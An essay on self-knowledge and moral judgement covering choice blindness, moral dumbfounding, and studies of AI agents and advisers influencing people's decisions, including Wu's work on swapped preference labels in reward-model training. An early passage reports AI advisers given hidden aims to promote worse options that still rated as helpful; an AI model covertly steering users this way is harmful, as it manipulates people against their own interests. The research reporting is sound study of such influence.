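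For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and the analysts didn't know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to stay honest, not to falsify data and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way.

On the four analytical choices, the analysts took the agent's side 86% of the time, when 50% would have meant that the agent had no influence. They often did so even after first taking the opposite side. The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation, and chance could explain the difference there. But the coin flips for the earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An analyst could therefore ignore the agent's opinion about what to recommend and still make a recommendation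 influenced by the earlier coin flips.

Afterwards, the analysts could in most cases correctly say what they had decided, and over half felt the recommendation was more theirs than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent.

The other 85% weren't necessarily confabulating. The researchers had asked them to justify their choices, and "the agent suggested it" is a weak justification. An analyst may have found the agent's argument convincing and given it as her reason, as people do with arguments they read in a book. Her stated reason would then be accurate, even though she didn't mention where she got it. Herdağdelen and colleagues accept that they can't tell whether analysts were persuaded or just went along with the agent.

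What an analyst leaves out still matters, because if the coin had landed the other way, she would probably have chosen the other option and defended it with the opposite argument. A farmer who loses the programme would want to know that, and so would a manager who thinks an independent expert has checked the agent's work. The sample was small, and KIberblick notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. But the effect on the four choices is too large for either point to explain.

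The agent in this study argued honestly for reasonable options. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports a study in which Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues tested advisers with worse aims. The 233 participants rated ways of handling financial or emotional problems, such as buying a fitness tracker or making up after a fight with a friend, before and after consulting an AI adviser. Some advisers had a hidden aim of promoting a worse option, and they raised the odds that people would prefer it roughly five- to eightfold.

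In the emotional cases, 86.5% of people called an adviser with a hidden aim helpful, compared with 87.2% for a neutral adviser. The figure fell to 75.6% when the adviser with a hidden aim also used persuasion tactics. Some people in that group may have sensed that something was wrong. But the researchers asked only whether the advice was helpful, not why people had changed their minds.

In *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026), the data scientist Stephen Turner recommends that analysts ask how their conclusions would change if they had made different choices. An analyst can do this without knowing what swayed her. If switching from yield per hectare to yield per dollar reverses her recommendation, her choice of measure needs a better justification.

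### What people miss about themselves

Nisbett and Wilson thought that people have direct access to much of the content of their minds, including what they are feeling, paying attention to and planning to do, but not to the processes that produce their judgements and choices. On this view, the shopper knows which stockings she prefers and the analyst knows which measure she used, but neither can tell by introspection what caused her choice.

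People know what they think now better than what they used to think, even about moral questions. In an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe, George Goethals and Richard Reckman asked high-school students for their views on busing children to achieve racial integration. One or two weeks later, the students discussed busing in small groups whose members agreed with each other, and a student working for the researchers argued against each group's view. Most of the students who had favoured busing came to oppose it. When asked to recall their original answers, they remembered, on average, having opposed it, even though the researchers had told them that they would check. No student said that the discussion had changed their mind.

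So the experiments mostly show gaps in people's knowledge of why they act, and the bystander studies also show that people wrongly predict how they would behave. The experiments don't show that people are usually wrong about which considerations they acted on. Ana left out a background influence, but she was right that she ran because someone was in trouble. If moral worth required her to know everything that affected her choice, hardly anyone would ever deserve praise, so the requirement seems too strong.

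The experiments are more worrying for moral improvement. According to Nisbett and Wilson, people explain their behaviour correctly when the real influence on it is one that their culture recognises. Stockbrokers and clinical psychologists have some idea of how they weigh evidence, probably because they were trained to do it that way. Children learn that people help because someone needs it and that employers hire the best candidate. If people draw on these lessons to explain themselves, they will tend to be right when they act for good reasons and wrong when something else sways them. Ana's explanation was accurate, but Dev and the director had more to correct, and their explanations hid what they needed to know.

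## Choice blindness and whether people know their own moral opinions

Johansson, Hall and colleagues, based mainly at Lund University in Sweden, borrowed a technique from stage magic to catch people giving false explanations. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), they showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. The experimenter then slid the chosen photograph across the table and sometimes asked for a reason. With three of the fifteen pairs, the experimenter used a hidden card to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

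Participants noticed 13% of these swaps at the time, and at most 26% counting everyone who later claimed to have noticed something. When they missed a swap, they explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. Some gave reasons that fitted only the rejected face, such as dark hair when the woman they had picked was blonde. Others praised the smile of a woman who wasn't smiling, apparently still describing their real choice. They explained swapped choices with as much detail, emotion and confidence as real ones. Johansson and colleagues named the effect choice blindness.

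People can't be expected to remember every face they have ever preferred. One might expect them to do better with their moral opinions.

### A survey that reversed its own statements

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people walking through a park to fill in a two-page survey on a clipboard. Some of the statements on the first page were printed on a slip of paper, lightly glued over reversed versions of them. When a participant folded the first page over the back of the clipboard, a patch of stronger glue pulled the slip off. When she turned back to that page, her ratings were still there, but some were now next to statements that meant the opposite.

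Of these people, 81 rated general principles, such as whether an action that might harm the innocent can still be permissible. The other 79 rated moral issues then in the Swedish news, including government surveillance of e-mail and the conflict between Israel and Hamas. Everyone used a scale from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). The experimenter then asked them to read aloud and explain three of their answers, two of which had been reversed. To avoid misunderstandings, the experimenter also summed up each answer by saying "so you do agree that" or "so you don't agree that", followed by the statement.

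Suppose Karin, a participant, marks 8 to agree that it is deplorable to hide immigrants whom the state has ordered to leave. A few minutes later, the statement has been swapped, and she reads aloud that hiding them is commendable, with her own 8 beside it. She may say that she must have misread the question, as people who caught a swap typically did, or she may explain that people in danger deserve shelter.

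People who rated principles caught 34% of the reversals straight away and claimed afterwards to have noticed roughly another 11%. For current issues, the figures were 49% and 1%. Hall and colleagues had expected people to miss more reversals of abstract principles, but the difference came mainly from politically active people, who caught more reversals on current issues. Altogether, 69% of participants accepted at least one of their two reversed answers.

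Three raters read transcripts of participants' explanations without knowing the original answers and judged which side each person was on. According to all three raters, 53% of participants argued for the opposite of their original view at least once. The further an original answer was from the middle of the scale, the more strongly people tended to defend its reverse.

The reversals that people missed moved their answers by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale, so the original answers were not lukewarm. People caught more reversals when they had answered strongly, but they still missed nearly a third of those at the ends of the scale. People who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better at catching reversals than anyone else, so someone who believes she has firm principles has little reason to assume that she would notice one.

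### Whether the new opinion lasts

*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments on whether people keep an opinion after defending it. The experiments took place at a Swedish university, with 140 and 232 participants. Participants used a tablet to mark how much they agreed with twelve political statements, on a line from 0 to 100. The tablet then moved two of their answers to the other side of the midpoint. Half of the participants only had to read these answers out and say what they implied, while the other half also had to explain them. Everyone could change an answer, and participants corrected about half of the altered ones.

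A few minutes later, participants rated the same statements on paper. Their ratings had moved towards the swapped answers they had accepted, by about 20 points on average when they had only read the answer out and about 30 when they had also explained it. A week later, with no reminder in between, the shifts were still about 10 and 20 points. By then, participants were on the opposite side of the midpoint from their original answer for more than 40% of accepted swaps, compared with 12% to 17% of the answers the tablet had not changed.

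These experiments give some support to the idea that a false account of oneself can come true. Summers, Velleman and Jefferson all expect people to move towards what they have said about themselves, and here people did so for a week after one short conversation. They moved towards whichever side the tablet had assigned them, which fits Jefferson's worry about bad reasons. Summers's account gives a large role to the reasons people offer, but people here shifted even when they offered none, so believing that one already holds an opinion may be enough to cause the shift.

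The extra effect of explaining is also less certain than it looks. People who had to explain their answers corrected about 55% of the swaps, while the others corrected about 45%. The explainers may have caught more of the swaps that touched their firmer opinions, leaving accepted swaps on opinions that were easier to move. This explanation is less likely because people's initial confidence in an answer hardly predicted how far they later moved. Still, when Strandberg and colleagues compared the two groups on all swapped answers, including the corrected ones, the difference in opinion shift shrank to about 3 points, which could be due to chance. People who talked for longer about a swap they had accepted also did not shift further.

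Choice blindness has appeared in several countries, but its effect on how people plan to vote is doubtful. During a close Swedish general election, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, altered people's survey answers to place them in the opposite political camp. People caught no more than 22% of the altered answers, and their voting intentions shifted. But Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, found no such shift in Argentina. *Depolarizing American voters* reports that false feedback made people in the United States see themselves as more open to rival candidates, "at least momentarily".

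### People who compare AI answers

Whether people's stated preferences are stable matters to developers of language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people compare pairs of answers from a model and say which is better, and developers use these choices to train the model.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) recruited 50 people online to compare 20 pairs of AI answers each and justify some of their choices on a separate page. Four times, this page showed them the answer they had rejected and told them they had chosen it. Participants detected 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 caught none. Wu also tried a version of the swap on fifteen language models.

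But most of them weren't clearly defending the substituted answer. Wu traced 34.5% of the justifications to the answer the person had chosen and 21% to the substitute. Another 35.5% were too vague to trace, such as "Good response. I like it". Language models did most of this sorting, so the exact shares are uncertain. Still, many of these people seem to have remembered what they liked and paid little attention to the page in front of them.

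A missed swap also doesn't mean the original choice was bad. Wu's 91% shows that asking people to justify their choices is a poor way to check that those choices were recorded correctly. It doesn't estimate how many labels are wrong, because in ordinary annotation work the developer records the choice and nobody replaces it.

Wu deliberately reversed some of the labels used to train reward models, which learn from human choices to score a model's answers. Reversing about a sixth of the labels for a smaller reward model, or a third for a larger one, halved the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers. The smaller model still identified the preferred answer almost as often as before, so a standard accuracy check could easily miss the damage. With half the labels reversed, picking the answer the smaller model scored highest was no better than picking one at random.

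### Why people miss the swaps

Karin may have no real opinion about hiding immigrants, and may have marked 8 only because she had to give a number. This would explain why people catch more swaps when their answers are extreme and they feel sure of them. Hall and colleagues reply that half the Swedish population would then have no opinion on the most prominent moral issues of the day. That would be surprising, but it could be true. The tablet experiments are better evidence against this reading. When nobody had tampered with people's ratings, they moved only a point or two on average over a week, and they would have moved much more if people had been answering at random.

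But Karin could give the same answer every time someone asks and still be easy to argue out of it. She may care about both the law and people in danger, and be unsure how to weigh them. If so, reading what she takes to be her own verdict could lead her to favor the side it supports. She would be wrong about her earlier verdict, but she might still know that she values both.

She may also have forgotten what she marked. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, researchers asked people to recall their original answers to a questionnaire. Where people had accepted a swap, they changed 68% of their answers in the direction of the swap, but they misreported only 19% of unaltered answers. Johansson, Hall and Sikstrom similarly found that people often remembered a swapped picture as their own choice. So ordinary forgetting isn't the whole explanation, and accepting a swap probably distorts memory. But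 Karin shouldn't need to remember her answer to notice the change. If she firmly disapproves of hiding immigrants, she should find it odd to hear herself praising it.

She might find it odd and still trust the paper. The mark is hers, and printed statements don't normally change, so it is reasonable for her to think she meant what the page says. Strandberg and colleagues similarly see the shifts in opinion as a reasonable response to strange evidence. A few minutes after a swap, people had moved roughly halfway towards the false answer, as one would expect if they weighted their memory and the record equally.

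Other research suggests that people rely on outside clues to what they chose. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found in *The right face at the wrong place* that people confidently rejected an outcome they had wanted if they had reached it through the wrong movement. Wu cites 2025 work by Nicolás Marchant and colleagues in which signs that the experimenter was incompetent influenced choice blindness. If trust explains much of the effect, Karin is not being foolish, but her own sense of what she thinks must be fairly weak evidence, since a sheet of paper can outweigh it.

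Some people may notice the swap and say nothing. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025), 41 people repeatedly chose the more beautiful of two colour photographs on a computer, which swapped eight of their choices. Participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time. The researchers then explained the trick and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all the pairs. Participants identified most of the swaps they hadn't mentioned, bringing the total recognised to 92%, and rarely picked a wrong pair. Their pupils had also widened, as pupils do when people are surprised, at swaps they hadn't reported at the time.

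Ten participants never mentioned the swaps during the session. Nine of them later said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing a picture they hadn't chosen. If they knew this when they gave those reasons, they were playing along rather than confabulating.

This is a serious problem for the experiments with pictures, and probably also for Wu's, where nine annotators caught no swaps while working but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. It is less of a problem for the moral survey. Hall and colleagues asked their participants increasingly direct questions at the end, and even showed them how the clipboard worked, so anyone who had noticed had an easy chance to say so, but few did. Playing along also doesn't explain why people's political opinions were still different a week later. Some people may feel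 that something is wrong without working out what it is, since Rieznik and colleagues found that people were less confident about swapped answers even when they didn't detect the swap.

Finally, Karin may have changed her mind as she read the page. She would then be right about what she thinks now and wrong only about having always thought it. The students who discussed busing in Goethals and Reckman's experiment made the same mistake after a real argument. This reading fits the lasting shifts well, at least for people who accepted a swap and went on to hold the new view. For them, choice blindness shows that they didn't know what they used to think or how they came to their present opinion.

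### From a reversed answer to a reversed act

Suppose Karin answers a knock at her door and finds a family that the state has ordered to leave. Her survey answer, swapped or not, is a poor guide to what she will do. Huckleberry Finn would have completely agreed that people should report runaway slaves, and would still have agreed after lying to protect Jim. Karin might defend the law in a park and take the family in that evening. If she does so because they are cold and frightened, she deserves praise on Arpaly's account, even if she does not know what she told the researchers.

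Choice blindness is more troubling for claims about virtue. Virtue involves accepting reasons wholeheartedly, and it is hard to believe that someone does this if she indicates that harming the innocent is never permissible and minutes later argues that it sometimes is. No one could rely on her stated principle to predict what she would do in an unfamiliar case, either.

It also matters for moral improvement. If Karin's opinion drifts and she believes she has always held the new one, she has no reason to ask whether the change was for the better.

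Hall and colleagues interpret the results more kindly, arguing that the most fixed opinions may not be the best ones to have, and that their participants were more open to change than anyone would have guessed. "I don't feel we have exposed people or fooled them," Hall told Scientific American. Their view seems right for a question like the conflict between Israel and Hamas, on which a thoughtful person might well hesitate. But people in the survey changed sides without hearing any new argument or fact, so their flexibility wasn't a response to better reasons.

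To test whether reversing people's answers also changes how they act, researchers would have to swap people's answers about a value and then watch what they do. For example, they could ask people how much it matters to be honest when nobody will find out, then raise some answers and lower others. Half of the people would explain their new answers. A week later, in what looks like an unrelated study, everyone would report their own score on a quiz that pays for correct answers, so they could cheat. Another group would need to argue for a view they knew wasn't theirs, because arguing for honesty might make people more honest whatever they believe about themselves. To avoid the problem with the tablet experiments, the comparison should include everyone whose answers were altered, even those who noticed the swap.

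No published experiment seems to have done this. The Lund researchers have shown that people become more likely to choose a face if they wrongly believe they chose it before, but choosing a face is a matter of taste. Strandberg's *The malleability of political attitudes* tracks the effects of swaps only as far as voting intentions and lasting opinions. Strandberg and colleagues acknowledge in their 2018 article that little is known about how swapping people's values would affect their behaviour.

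Ambrus (2023) comes closest in *Flexibility is the Key to Stability*, but does so in two separate experiments. In one, 535 people ranked themselves against others on traits such as honesty and kindness, and a computer moved some rankings up or down by 20 points out of 100. People were less likely to correct a flattering change than an unflattering one. This fits the worry that flattering mistakes last longest, but Ambrus didn't measure how these people behaved.

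The other experiment measured behaviour but did not involve a swap. Before ranking themselves on honesty and considerateness, some people were asked whether they would rank above a very high or very low number of other participants, a question meant to nudge their rankings in a flattering or unflattering direction. Everyone then received 75p and could share it with a stranger. People who got the flattering version gave away 38p on average, and those who got the unflattering version gave 33p.

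This result is weaker than Ambrus suggests. The statistical test treated 193 people as 386 separate observations. If each person counts once, a difference this large would turn up by chance about 7% of the time. The flattering question also didn't noticeably raise people's opinion of themselves, so it is unclear why it would have made them more generous.

In a study from a different area, *Lasting False Beliefs and Their Behavioral Consequences*, researchers falsely suggested to 180 people that egg salad had made them ill as children. A minority came to believe it, and the researchers tracked effects on behaviour for up to four months. A similar study of people's beliefs about their own honesty or generosity would be harder to run, partly because lowering someone's opinion of her own honesty could harm her. Researchers could avoid most of that risk by altering answers only to make people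 appear more honest or generous, and comparing these people with others whose answers were unchanged.

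## Moral dumbfounding and judgements that people cannot justify

In the choice blindness experiments, people gave reasons for opinions they had rejected a few minutes earlier. In moral dumbfounding, which is close to the reverse, people stick to a moral judgement but can't give a reason for it. Some psychologists took this as evidence that moral judgements seldom rest on reasons.

### Julie and Mark

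In *Moral dumbfounding*, Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) told roughly thirty University of Virginia students a story about a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, who decide to have sex while on holiday together in France. Julie is on the pill, and Mark uses a condom as well. They enjoy it but decide not to do it again, and keeping the secret makes them feel closer. The students had to say whether this was OK.

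The researchers wrote the story so that nobody comes to harm. In another story, a woman who works in a pathology lab cooks and eats a piece of a corpse that the lab is about to discard. Two more tasks tested what the students would do themselves. The experimenter offered them juice in which he had dipped a sterilised cockroach, and two dollars to sign a paper selling him their soul. A note at the bottom of the paper said it was not a binding contract. For comparison, the students discussed whether a man called Heinz should steal a drug to save his dying wife, a dilemma with obvious reasons on both sides.

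The interviewer argued against whatever the students said. If they brought up the dangers of inbreeding, he reminded them that the siblings had used contraception. If they said Julie and Mark would suffer for it, he pointed out that no harm had come to them. At first 20% of the students said the siblings' behaviour was OK, and by the end 32% did.

The researchers defined dumbfounding as "the stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a moral judgment without supporting reasons". They looked for students who dropped their arguments, seemed confused or admitted that they had no reason. They also looked for unsupported declarations, such as "It's just wrong to do that!"

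The study appeared only as a psychology department report and never went through peer review. According to *Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement* (2018), the study was for many years the only direct evidence that dumbfounding exists. The study became famous because of the theory one of its authors built on it.

### Intuition first, reasons afterwards

On a rationalist view of moral judgement, people reach a verdict by reasoning about the facts and their principles. If so, someone who loses all her reasons should change her mind, or at least become unsure. Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail*, argued that moral judgement usually starts with an intuition instead. An intuition is a judgement that appears in the mind suddenly, with a feeling of approval or disapproval, and the person isn't aware of any steps that led to it. Reasoning comes later, mostly to defend the verdict.

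A student who hears about Julie and Mark feels revulsion and immediately judges that what they did was wrong. She then looks for reasons, and the first one she finds is inbreeding. When the interviewer rules it out, her verdict doesn't change, because it never depended on inbreeding. According to Haidt, many people eventually admit that they can't explain their verdict but still insist that the act is wrong.

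If this is right, dumbfounding has much the same cause as confabulation. The shoppers in the stocking experiment easily found reasons for their choices, but nobody refuted those reasons.

Haidt called his theory the social intuitionist model because he thought moral reasoning mattered mainly between people. Suppose a man sees nothing wrong with reading his teenage daughter's messages. A friend asks how he would have felt if his own father had done it, and he suddenly sees reading them as a betrayal. On Haidt's model, the friend's question changed his mind by giving him a new intuition. The model allows people to reason their way to a judgement alone, or to reach a new intuition by looking at a case from another side, but Haidt thought both were rare.

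Some later evidence gives private reasoning a larger role. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes research in which people who thought about the reasons for their choices became more sensitive to moral norms. Their sensitivity to consequences did not change. The model can accommodate some effects like this, but they count against the idea that people use reasons only to defend verdicts they have already reached. They also suggest that an interviewer who keeps asking for reasons may affect the judgement he is studying.

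### Whether the students believed the story

Dumbfounding supports Haidt's model only if dumbfounded people really have no reasons. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that most people don't believe the story. They asked 24 students to rate how believable various parts of it were, from 0 to 100. The average rating was 83 for the claim that Julie and Mark would keep their secret, but only 25 for the claim that sex wouldn't damage their relationship and 20 for the claim that it would have no bad consequences for the siblings or those close to them.

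The researchers then interviewed 28 other students much as the original study had. Of these, 21 disapproved of what Julie and Mark did, and none changed their minds when the interviewer argued that no harm had occurred or would occur. Fifteen chose the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong, which counts as dumbfounding by the usual standard.

Yet all 21 said they couldn't believe the siblings' behaviour would have no bad consequences. Seventeen had also given reasons that the interviewer's argument didn't address, such as that the siblings could have hurt each other or that incest is wrong in itself. When the researchers asked students why they had dropped their reasons, most said they had felt pressured to, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm were possible, but six couldn't explain it.

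In a third study, 53 students answered questions about the story in surveys several weeks apart. Royzman and colleagues looked for students who believed that the siblings' behaviour was harmless and that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it hurts someone. These students had neither harm nor the broken norm as a reason to disapprove. Only 14 students held both beliefs, and four of them had still judged that the behaviour was not OK. In interviews, one of the four changed her verdict, another gave up the second belief, and a third explained that he had only been reporting what most people think. That left one dumbfounded student out of 53.

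This is strong evidence that the original method exaggerated dumbfounding, but weaker evidence that dumbfounding hardly exists. Only 14 of the 53 students could have counted as dumbfounded, so one in 14 is a fairer figure than one in 53. Fourteen people are too few to show that something is rare. The interviews also put the four students under pressure to be consistent, which is a problem for researchers who blame dumbfounding on social pressure.

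People may also doubt the story because of their verdict. Someone who is sure that Julie and Mark did wrong may find it hard to believe that everything turned out well for them. Royzman and colleagues accept this possibility but point out that people who sincerely expect harm still have a reason to disapprove. They do, but if they expect harm only because they already disapprove, that reason doesn't explain their judgement.

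### The drunk driver who gets home safely

A person who accepts that an act harmed nobody can still object that it risked harm. *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding* (Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2019) compares Julie and Mark to a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone. Most people would still blame the driver for the risk he took. Similarly, Julie and Mark couldn't know in advance that their relationship would survive.

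In several experiments, people rated how wrong an act was and how likely it was to have caused harm. The acts included cannibalism and sex with a dead coyote, and one story was a version of Julie and Mark's in which they were cousins instead of siblings. People who saw more risk of harm judged the acts more harshly, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.64. But disgust was more closely related to people's verdicts than perceived risk was in five of the six stories for which the researchers measured both.

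To test whether thoughts of risk affect judgements, the researchers had some people read about three ways the act could have caused harm. For Julie and Mark, these were pregnancy, damage to their relationship and discovery by friends or family. Other people read about trivial differences, such as a holiday in Switzerland instead of France. On a seven-point scale of wrongness, the first group rated Julie and Mark's act 5.04 on average and the second group rated it 4.57. For the woman who ate part of a corpse, the averages were 6.46 and 6.11.

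So reminding people of risks makes them judge somewhat more harshly. However, people who got no reminder already judged both acts fairly harshly, and the experiment can't show whether they were thinking of risk. If they were, the reminder should perhaps have made even less difference. Stanley and colleagues seem right about the more modest point that someone who can't immediately state a reason may still have one.

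### Agreeing with a reason and judging by it

People may also agree with a reason that had nothing to do with their judgement. McHugh, McGann and colleagues, in *Reasons or rationalizations*, give the example of Pat, who turns down a swim because getting changed and dried is too much effort. His friend John adds that the place will be packed because there is a surfing competition on. Pat replies, "Yeah exactly!" He agrees that this is a good reason to stay away, but he had already decided not to go before John mentioned it.

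McHugh and colleagues thought Royzman's method had the same flaw, because it counted anyone who agreed with a reason as having based their judgement on it. In three online studies, people read about Julie and Mark, explained their verdicts in their own words and read arguments against those verdicts. They then chose one of three answers: that there was nothing wrong, that it was wrong and they could give a valid reason, or that it was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason. The researchers counted only the last answer as dumbfounding.

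The same group had used this measure earlier in *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2017). They found dumbfounding rates of 20% and 16% in two computer-based studies, or 32% and 24% if unsupported declarations also counted. No interviewer was there to argue with the participants, so embarrassment in front of one can't be the whole explanation.

In the later studies, the rate of dumbfounding depended on which participants the researchers excluded. Under Royzman's rule, they excluded everyone who agreed with either of two reasons for disapproving, that the act might do harm or that breaking a moral norm is wrong in itself. Under their own rule, they excluded people only if they had also mentioned that reason when explaining their verdict. In the second and third studies, the researchers added a further test by asking people who appealed to harm whether they also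 objected to boxing, contact sports and risky activities in general.

| People in the study | Dumbfounded, with nobody excluded | Excluding people who agreed with a reason | Excluding only people who also stated it | Adding the test of consistency about harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 20 of 110 (18%) | 0 of 14 | 8 of 52 (15%) | Not tested |
| 111 | 21 of 111 (19%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 9 of 61 (15%) | 10 of 73 (14%) |
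| 502 | 88 of 502 (18%) | 9 of 84 (11%) | 52 of 294 (18%) | 69 of 345 (20%) |

The largest study found some dumbfounding even under Royzman's rule. The best evidence against that rule comes from participants who said Julie and Mark did nothing wrong. In each study, more than half of these participants had agreed with at least one of the reasons for condemning what the pair did. They clearly weren't judging by that reason, so agreeing with it can't show that other participants were judging by it.

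The test of consistency is less convincing. Only one person in the second study objected to everything on the list. But someone can reasonably think that siblings shouldn't risk their relationship for an evening's fun and still enjoy watching rugby, where the players know the risks and follow rules. McHugh and colleagues acknowledge that people may use narrower principles about harm than the one tested.

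Requiring people to state their reason avoids crediting them with reasons that they only agreed to later, as Pat did. But it also treats anyone who judges by a reason she can't put into words as if she had none.

It is also unclear what counts as stating a reason. In their earlier work, McHugh and colleagues treated "because it's incest" as a sign of dumbfounding, while Royzman's group treats it as an appeal to a rule. Royzman's reading seems fairer. If someone refuses to pocket a stranger's phone "because that's stealing", few people would deny that she has given a reason, even if she couldn't explain what makes stealing wrong.

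### Dumbfounding outside Western countries

McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, gave the same kind of test to people from China, India and a group of mainly Middle Eastern and North African countries. Most participants judged four stories. Among 42 Chinese students, 50% said at least once that an act was wrong but that they couldn't think of a reason. So did 49% of 181 Indians and 39% of the 253 people in the third group. Rates for single stories were lower, ranging from 9% for one about a man who breaks a promise to his dying mother to 38% for one about cannibalism, in a separate group of 123 Chinese students. Nearly all the participants had links to a university, so they may not be typical of their countries.

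In one of the four stories, a well-known dilemma, somebody pushes a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. Of the Indian participants, 26% said that this was wrong but that they couldn't think of a reason, a higher rate than for incest or cannibalism. The obvious reason is that the push kills a man, and it is hard to believe that they had missed it. They had just read arguments defending the push, and probably meant that they couldn't answer them. If so, some of the people who admit to having no reason for condemning Julie and Mark may also mean only that they can't answer the arguments against their view.

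McHugh and colleagues suggest that people learn to class acts as right or wrong partly through practice, without anyone explaining why. They expect dumbfounding to be most common where people consistently condemn something but rarely discuss it, as with taboos. To show how little people discuss incest, they cite a 2016 Scottish petition to legalise it between consenting adults, which a parliamentary committee rejected in less than a minute.

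### Having a reason, stating it and being right

Suppose Grace works in a care home, and a colleague puts a clown's hat on a woman with advanced dementia and photographs her for a laugh. The woman doesn't notice, and he deletes the picture before anyone else sees it. Grace takes the hat off and tells him that this was wrong. When he asks who got hurt, she says, "Nobody, I suppose. You just don't do that."

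Grace would count as dumbfounded, but she probably has a reason. Perhaps she objects to his using a helpless person for his own amusement. We can check this without asking her to explain herself. If she wouldn't mind the woman putting the hat on herself and laughing in the mirror, or everyone wearing hats at a birthday party, then her judgement depends on something that matters morally, even if she can't put it into words.

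In 2006, Fiery Cushman, Liane Young and Marc Hauser reported that people judge harm more severely when someone uses it as a means to an end than when it is a foreseen side effect. Most people whose judgements followed this distinction couldn't state it when they tried to justify their answers.

Grace also seems to be right, and her failure to defend her judgement is no evidence against it. But a man who disapproves of two men holding hands might also be unable to say who gets hurt, and might also insist that people just don't do that. If he doesn't object to a man and a woman holding hands, his judgement depends on the sex of the couple, which is not a good reason to condemn anyone. He is as dumbfounded as Grace, but he is wrong. Other people defend terrible judgements fluently, as slave owners did. Huckleberry Finn could give several reasons for betraying Jim and none for protecting him.

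The dumbfounding experiments therefore test whether people can state a reason and defend it against objections, but they don't directly show whether people have reasons, which is what Haidt and Royzman disagree about. A better test would be to change the story and see whether the verdict changes. For example, Julie and Mark could be in their seventies, with no other family, or they could have grown up apart and met only that summer. If people were much less critical of versions in which less harm was possible, then harm was probably among their reasons, whether or not they could say so. If they condemned every version equally, they more likely hold a rule against incest or simply find it revolting.

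Neither kind of experiment can show whether harmless incest is wrong. That depends on whether there are good reasons against it, and a student who has just heard the story may not be the best person to find them.

### Whether good people must be able to explain their judgements

In Plato's *Laches*, Socrates asks two generals what courage is and suggests that if they know, they must be able to say, but neither can. The contemporary philosopher Alison Hills similarly argues that a good person needs moral understanding, which includes the ability to explain in her own words why something is right or wrong. Someone who believes that eating meat is wrong only because a trusted friend told her so may be right, but she doesn't understand why.

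The requirement seems too strong as a claim about single acts. Grace did the right thing when she took off the hat. If she did it because her colleague was making fun of a helpless woman, she also deserves praise on Arpaly's account, even though she couldn't name her reason.

The requirement is more plausible for full virtue, but even Aristotle doesn't clearly support it. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he advises people to listen to those who are experienced and older even when they can't prove what they say, because experience has taught them to see correctly. Hills could reply that Grace would be a better carer if she could explain herself. She could teach new staff, and she might notice less obvious ways of demeaning residents, such as chatting about them as if they weren't in the room. Being able to explain their judgements therefore helps people act well, though they can often manage without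 it.

Giving a reason for a judgement also doesn't show that someone knows why she made it. If Haidt is even partly right, many participants who gave reasons found them only after they had reached a verdict. A person who says "I can't think of a reason" may then have a more accurate view of herself than one who gives a reason when asked. But she can also be wrong, as were many of Royzman's students, who said they had no strong reason when they had one.

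It is also unclear whether people should give up a judgement they can't defend. A pensioner who can't say what is wrong with a salesman's investment scheme is still wise not to sign, since he may be better at arguing than she is. She has less excuse for holding on to a judgement she can't explain if it condemns someone else, because that person suffers if she is wrong.

People who want to punish others, or make laws for them, therefore owe an explanation that private individuals often don't. The Scottish committee dismissed its petition on the grounds that there was no public interest in pursuing it. That doesn't justify the law to somebody who could go to prison under it. Grace didn't need an argument to take off the hat, but she will need one if she wants her colleague disciplined, because he can fairly ask what he did wrong. If she can only say that people just don't do that, the manager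 can't tell whether she has noticed something important or is merely shocked.

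## Whether people who know themselves better behave better

Experiments in which shoppers misexplained their choice of stockings and Swedes defended the reverse of their stated opinions show that people often know little about their own reasons and opinions. Nobody has shown that these people behaved any worse for it. If people who know themselves well treat others no better than people who don't, self-knowledge isn't much of a practical aid to good conduct. Testing this requires measuring how well people know themselves and then observing how they behave.

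### Measuring accuracy and conduct separately

The obvious way to test this is to score each person on self-knowledge and conduct, then check whether the two scores rise together. Researchers usually score self-knowledge by comparing what people say about themselves with external evidence, such as their friends' ratings or their actual behaviour. This method can be seriously inaccurate for moral self-knowledge.

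A researcher who scores self-knowledge by the gap between what people say they would do and what they actually do can find that accurate people behave better, even if nobody in the study has any insight into themselves. Suppose everyone in an accounts office says they would own up to nine out of ten billing errors made in their favour. Over the next year, Owen owns up to eight out of ten and Leila to three. Both gave the same flattering answer, and Owen's was more accurate only because he behaved better. Where people underrate themselves, the same method would make the accurate ones seem to behave worse.

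A better measure would ask each person to rank ten situations by how likely she is to be dishonest in them, then check the ranking against a month of records. A person can get the ranking right or wrong regardless of how honest she is. The researcher would then observe how the same people behaved in other settings.

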